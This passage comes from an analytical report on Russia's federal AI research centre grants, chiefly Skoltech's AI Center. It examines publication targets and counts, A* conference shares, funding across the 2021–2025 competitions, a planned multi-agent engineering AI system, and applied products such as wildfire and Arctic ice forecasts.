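That 90 is separate from the six centers' joint target of 90 articles and 90 conference papers, which covered four years and included a quota of 36 of each for 2024. The ministry's figures cover the whole country for a single year, including researchers who never received any of the centers' money. Russia could therefore have met its national target even if Skoltech had missed its own.

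The journal article count also depends heavily on the database. For 2023, Minobrnauki's *В 2023 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили плановые значения* reported 77 articles in Web of Science and 137 in Scopus, against a target of 60. For 2024, the ministry gave only one count and did not say how it had treated the two databases.

Another indicator, the h-index, suggests that the ministry used Scopus. A country's h-index is 78 if 78 of its papers have at least 78 citations each. Russia's h-index in AI was 84 in Web of Science and 76 in Scopus in 2023, and the ministry reported 78 for 2024. An h-index rarely falls, because citations accumulate, so 78 fits Scopus much better. If the 165 articles are also a Scopus count, output grew by about 20% in a year, and a comparison with the Web of Science figure would wrongly suggest that it had doubled.

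The 111 conference papers are more than three times the 2019 total of 33. But the big AI conferences were also accepting far more papers by 2024, so some of the increase would probably have happened without the project.

### No public results by center

There seems to be no public table comparing each center's results with its quotas. The centers reported to the government and chose which results to make public. HSE University's *From Drones to Diagnosing Dyslexia in Children* reported 25 applied projects with industrial partners, while ITMO News reported 22 partners since 2021. A count of projects is hard to compare with a count of partners, let alone with Skoltech's results. In November 2023, HSE, ITMO and Innopolis presented two years of results to Digital Economy for an analytical report on the centers.

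Skoltech's partners have not disclosed what they paid either. At least 648 million of the center's 1.4 billion rubles in research funding for 2022 to 2024 came from outside the federal grant. That sum includes both partners' money and grants from science foundations, and Skoltech did not say how much came from each. The government had planned for about 240 million per center from outside the state budget in those years, so the center exceeded that amount if partners paid at least 40% of the 648 million.

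The Accounts Chamber, Russia's state auditor, does not appear to have published an audit of the project. Nearly all the figures come from the ministries that ran it and the institutions it funded.

### Skoltech's share of Russian AI papers

Skoltech's publications are easier to assess because another university has measured them. Skoltech (2026) reported that its researchers accounted for around 20% of Russia's contribution to A* papers in AI and machine learning from 2020 to 2025, the most of any Russian university. The figure comes from a study of the BRICS countries by HSE University's Scientometrics Center. HSE competes with Skoltech for students and grants, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate Skoltech's share.

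The study used Scopus data on ten conferences in the A* class of the ICORE 2026 ranking, in fields that included machine learning, computer vision and language processing. *Russia on the Global Artificial Intelligence Scene*, an earlier analysis of Scopus data, pointed out that computer scientists publish most of their original results at conferences and not in journals, so conferences are a sensible thing to count. But this choice puts applied work at a disadvantage, because a useful paper on oil reservoirs in a geology journal would not be counted.

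Skoltech also said that it led the nearest Russian university by "more than 27%". This must be a relative difference, since a university with a 20% share cannot lead by 27 percentage points. The runner-up therefore had a little under 16%.

HSE's figure is not comparable with the nearly 40% that Kuleshov claimed for Skoltech in 2021, because he did not say what he had counted and most of HSE's period came after he spoke. HSE's figure is about half of Kuleshov's, and the treatment of joint papers alone could explain that gap. For example, if Skoltech wrote four of ten Russian papers, each with one other Russian university, its share would be 40% with full credit for each joint paper, but 20% if the two universities split the credit equally.

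Skoltech did not say which method HSE used, though the word "contribution" suggests split credit. Skoltech said its researchers produced more than 300 A* papers from 2020 to 2026, or about 45 a year, which is around 40% of the 111 papers in the official count for 2024. The two lists of conferences may differ, and output must have varied from year to year, but this rough comparison makes it at least plausible that both percentages are about right.

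Neither one isolates the effect of the grant. HSE's period began in 2020, well over a year before Skoltech won, and it covers the whole university, not just the center. Yearly shares from before and after the award would help, but the war would make even those hard to interpret. Skoltech's *Стратегия 2026//2030* (2025) acknowledges that the university lost a noticeable part of its key professors in 2022 because of sanctions, and that this hurt its research. The grant may therefore have helped a lot even if Skoltech's share only held steady, and a rising share could simply mean that rivals had lost more people.

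Chernyshenko made a bigger claim in June 2025, when he announced the winners of the competition's third wave. In Skoltech's English version, he said that the centers funded so far "now account for nearly half of all AI research output in Russia". In ITMO News's translation, he said that the third-wave centers held about half of a national "scientific reserve", roughly the stock of research that later projects can build on. The third-wave grants could not have produced anything yet, so he may have meant the winners' earlier work.

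Neither version gives a measure or a source. If Chernyshenko meant A* papers, his claim is believable, because Skoltech and the runner-up alone would account for about 36% of them by HSE's figures. But the centers went to universities and institutes that were already among the strongest in the country, so they could easily produce half of Russia's AI research even if the grants changed little.

He also cited President Vladimir Putin's target of at least 450 papers at A* conferences by 2030. This is presumably a yearly figure, since 450 over six years would mean fewer papers per year than in 2024. To reach it, Russia's output would have to grow about 26% a year, close to its 27% average from 2019 to 2024.

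### The competitions of 2023 and 2025

The government held a second competition in 2023 and required each center to specialize in an industry. Novosibirsk State University, one of the six winners, planned to spend more than 900 million rubles on its center over three years, including 300 million from partners such as Sber and the telecom company Rostelecom, according to the university's *NSU Receives Grant to Create “Smart City” Artificial Intelligence Center*.

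Skoltech won again in the third wave, in June 2025. The competition drew 19 applications, about half as many as in 2021, and had seven winners. According to HSE University, these were the six winners from 2021 and Lomonosov Moscow State University. In its slides, the agency that coordinates the centers counts 13 leading AI research centers in Russia, which matches the number of different winners across the three waves if all the 2023 winners were new.

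| | First wave, 2021 | Second wave, 2023 | Third wave, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Length of grant | 4 years | 3 years (Novosibirsk) | 2 years |
| Federal money per center | Up to 902 million rubles | About 600 million (Novosibirsk) | 676 million |
| Average per year | 226 million | 200 million | 338 million |
| Partners' share of the total | 23% planned | 33% planned (Novosibirsk) | At least 30% required |

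Skoltech put the new grant at about 301 million rubles for 2025 and 375 million for 2026. These sums are about 20% and 50% higher than the first grant's cap of 250.6 million rubles a year from 2022 to 2024. Russian prices rose quickly over the period, so the increase was smaller after inflation.

The companies' obligation grew faster. If "30% of the budget" means 30% of the grant and the partners' money combined, Skoltech's partners had to contribute at least 129 million rubles in 2025 and 161 million in 2026. Under the plan for the first grant, they were expected to contribute 80 million a year. Skoltech has not said which companies agreed to pay this or how much they promised. ITMO named Sber, the oil company Tatneft and an industry association as the sources of an expected 340 million over two years.

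The government's priorities had changed as well. In 2023 Digital Economy had criticized the first centers for doing only fundamental research. Two years later Chernyshenko said that Putin and the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, wanted more fundamental research. The jury chose the winners using ten priority fields that scientists had set at a planning session in 2024. The winning subjects included strong AI, large general-purpose models and multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs work together.

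The Ministry of Economic Development held the competition, but a project office at the Skolkovo Foundation, the Strategic Agency for Supporting and Shaping AI Developments, coordinated it and now oversees the grants. This is awkward because the foundation is also Skoltech's largest single source of money, with a planned 3.9 billion rubles in 2026, and the two share a joint development strategy. There is no sign that this helped Skoltech, since the other five winners of 2021 also won again. But neither Skoltech's announcement nor ITMO's gives any scores, so an outsider can't check.

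In the more cautious of its two scenarios, Skoltech expects 600 million rubles a year in research grants through 2030. If that figure includes the AI Center's federal grant, the grant accounts for more than 60% of it in 2026. The grant ends at the close of that year, so the university is assuming that it can replace the money.

### A set of AI agents for engineers

Skoltech won its second federal grant in 2025 with a program called "Engineering Artificial Intelligence". The program centers on MAS AI, a library of software agents that another AI program manages. Skoltech wants the agents to cover all of an engineer's work, from finding data to producing and checking computer-aided design (CAD) drawings. The announcement does not mention carbon footprints, the subject of the 2021 program.

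Skoltech's announcement does not describe the architecture in detail. For a bracket that holds up a pipe, a system of this kind might work as follows:

1. One agent searches technical standards and old projects for the load and the permitted materials.
2. Another writes the instructions from which CAD software draws the bracket.
3. A conventional physics program calculates the stress in the metal.
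4. A checking agent compares the stress with the standard and sends the drawing back if the bracket is too weak.

The last step matters because mistakes add up. If five agents work in sequence and each is right 95% of the time, the whole sequence is right only about 77% of the time, assuming independent errors and no checks. A language model can also make up a standard. For 2025, Skoltech planned to study ways to reduce such hallucinations and to continue its earlier work on hybrid models that combine machine learning with physics. A check catches only the faults it tests for. For example, the stress calculation would reject a weak bracket but pass one that no mechanic could reach with a wrench.

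For 2025 Skoltech also promised the basic architecture, a trial of automatic code correction with an industrial partner, a new computing cluster and courses in generative AI. For 2026 it promised to complete pilots in the oil and gas industry and produce a prototype that could generate and check CAD drawings.

Skoltech forecast that the system could cut software testing time by up to 50% and design costs by up to 30%. It called these "early estimates" and gave no baseline or method. Both figures are upper limits, so a 5% saving would be consistent with them. If testing takes a fifth of a project's schedule, halving the testing time would shorten the whole project by only 10%.

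### Progress by December 2026

Work on an agent system was under way by the summer of 2025. Skoltech advertised a five-month internship, starting in August, on a "functional multi-agent engineering system" built with language models. Applicants had to know how to program a numerical solver, the kind of physics program in the third step above. The notice listed the compensation as "A* publications, valuable modern experience".

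Industry also showed some interest. More than 120 scientists and practitioners from fields such as oil and gas, metallurgy and car manufacturing attended a seminar on AI-assisted design that the center held with the Skolkovo Foundation, according to Skoltech's *Generative design* (2025). In the autumn Skoltech hosted a planning session to set priorities for 2025 and 2026. Skoltech (2025) said the resulting agenda included pilots with "measurable KPIs" (key performance indicators).

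By early December 2026, however, Skoltech does not appear to have announced a finished prototype or any results from the oil and gas pilots. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because the program still had a few weeks to run and oil companies often keep pilot results to themselves. In September Skoltech still listed engineering AI among the center's research subjects. ITMO has been more public about its work on agents. *Key solutions presented at AIMission*, in ITMO News, describes an ITMO system that automates the development of multi-agent AI and, ITMO said, can replace "an entire team of developers and architects".

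Skoltech's older work was closer to everyday use. Skoltech (2025) described seven technologies that its AI, biology and photonics centers showed at an exhibition in September 2025. The engineering agents were not among them, but several of the others resemble projects from the first grant:

- **Wildfires:** a service forecasts the probability of fire for every Russian region, five days ahead. The emergencies ministry was using it under a special license.
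- **Satellite images:** software sharpens images up to four times. The Sputniks group of companies licensed it and was putting it into use.
- **Arctic ice:** a system makes daily 72-hour forecasts for the whole Northern Sea Route, at a resolution of 3 to 4 km.
- **Air pollution:** a program traces emissions back to their source from the readings of monitoring stations and a simulation of the wind.

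The wildfire service and the image software have named users, so they are better evidence of practical results than the center's general statements about "major industrial corporations". Skoltech did not say which center built which product, but the wildfire service very likely came from the AI Center, which applied in 2022 for a patent on predicting the spread of wildfires. The phrase "undergoing operational use" could mean that the ministry relied on the service or that it was still trying it out.

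The ice forecasts now cover a much larger area than the three regions in the 2022 paper, but they extend three days ahead instead of ten. Skoltech gave no accuracy figure for them. It expected to open the service to the public "in the near future" and to sell operational forecasts by subscription. In 2023 Burnaev had expected commercial operation to start the following year.

Skoltech's strategy, which its trustees approved six weeks after the exhibition, names three centers as examples of the institute's competitive advantage. It cites the wireless center's technology for 4G and 5G networks, the energy center's pilot production line for battery materials, and the number of A* papers from the AI Center.
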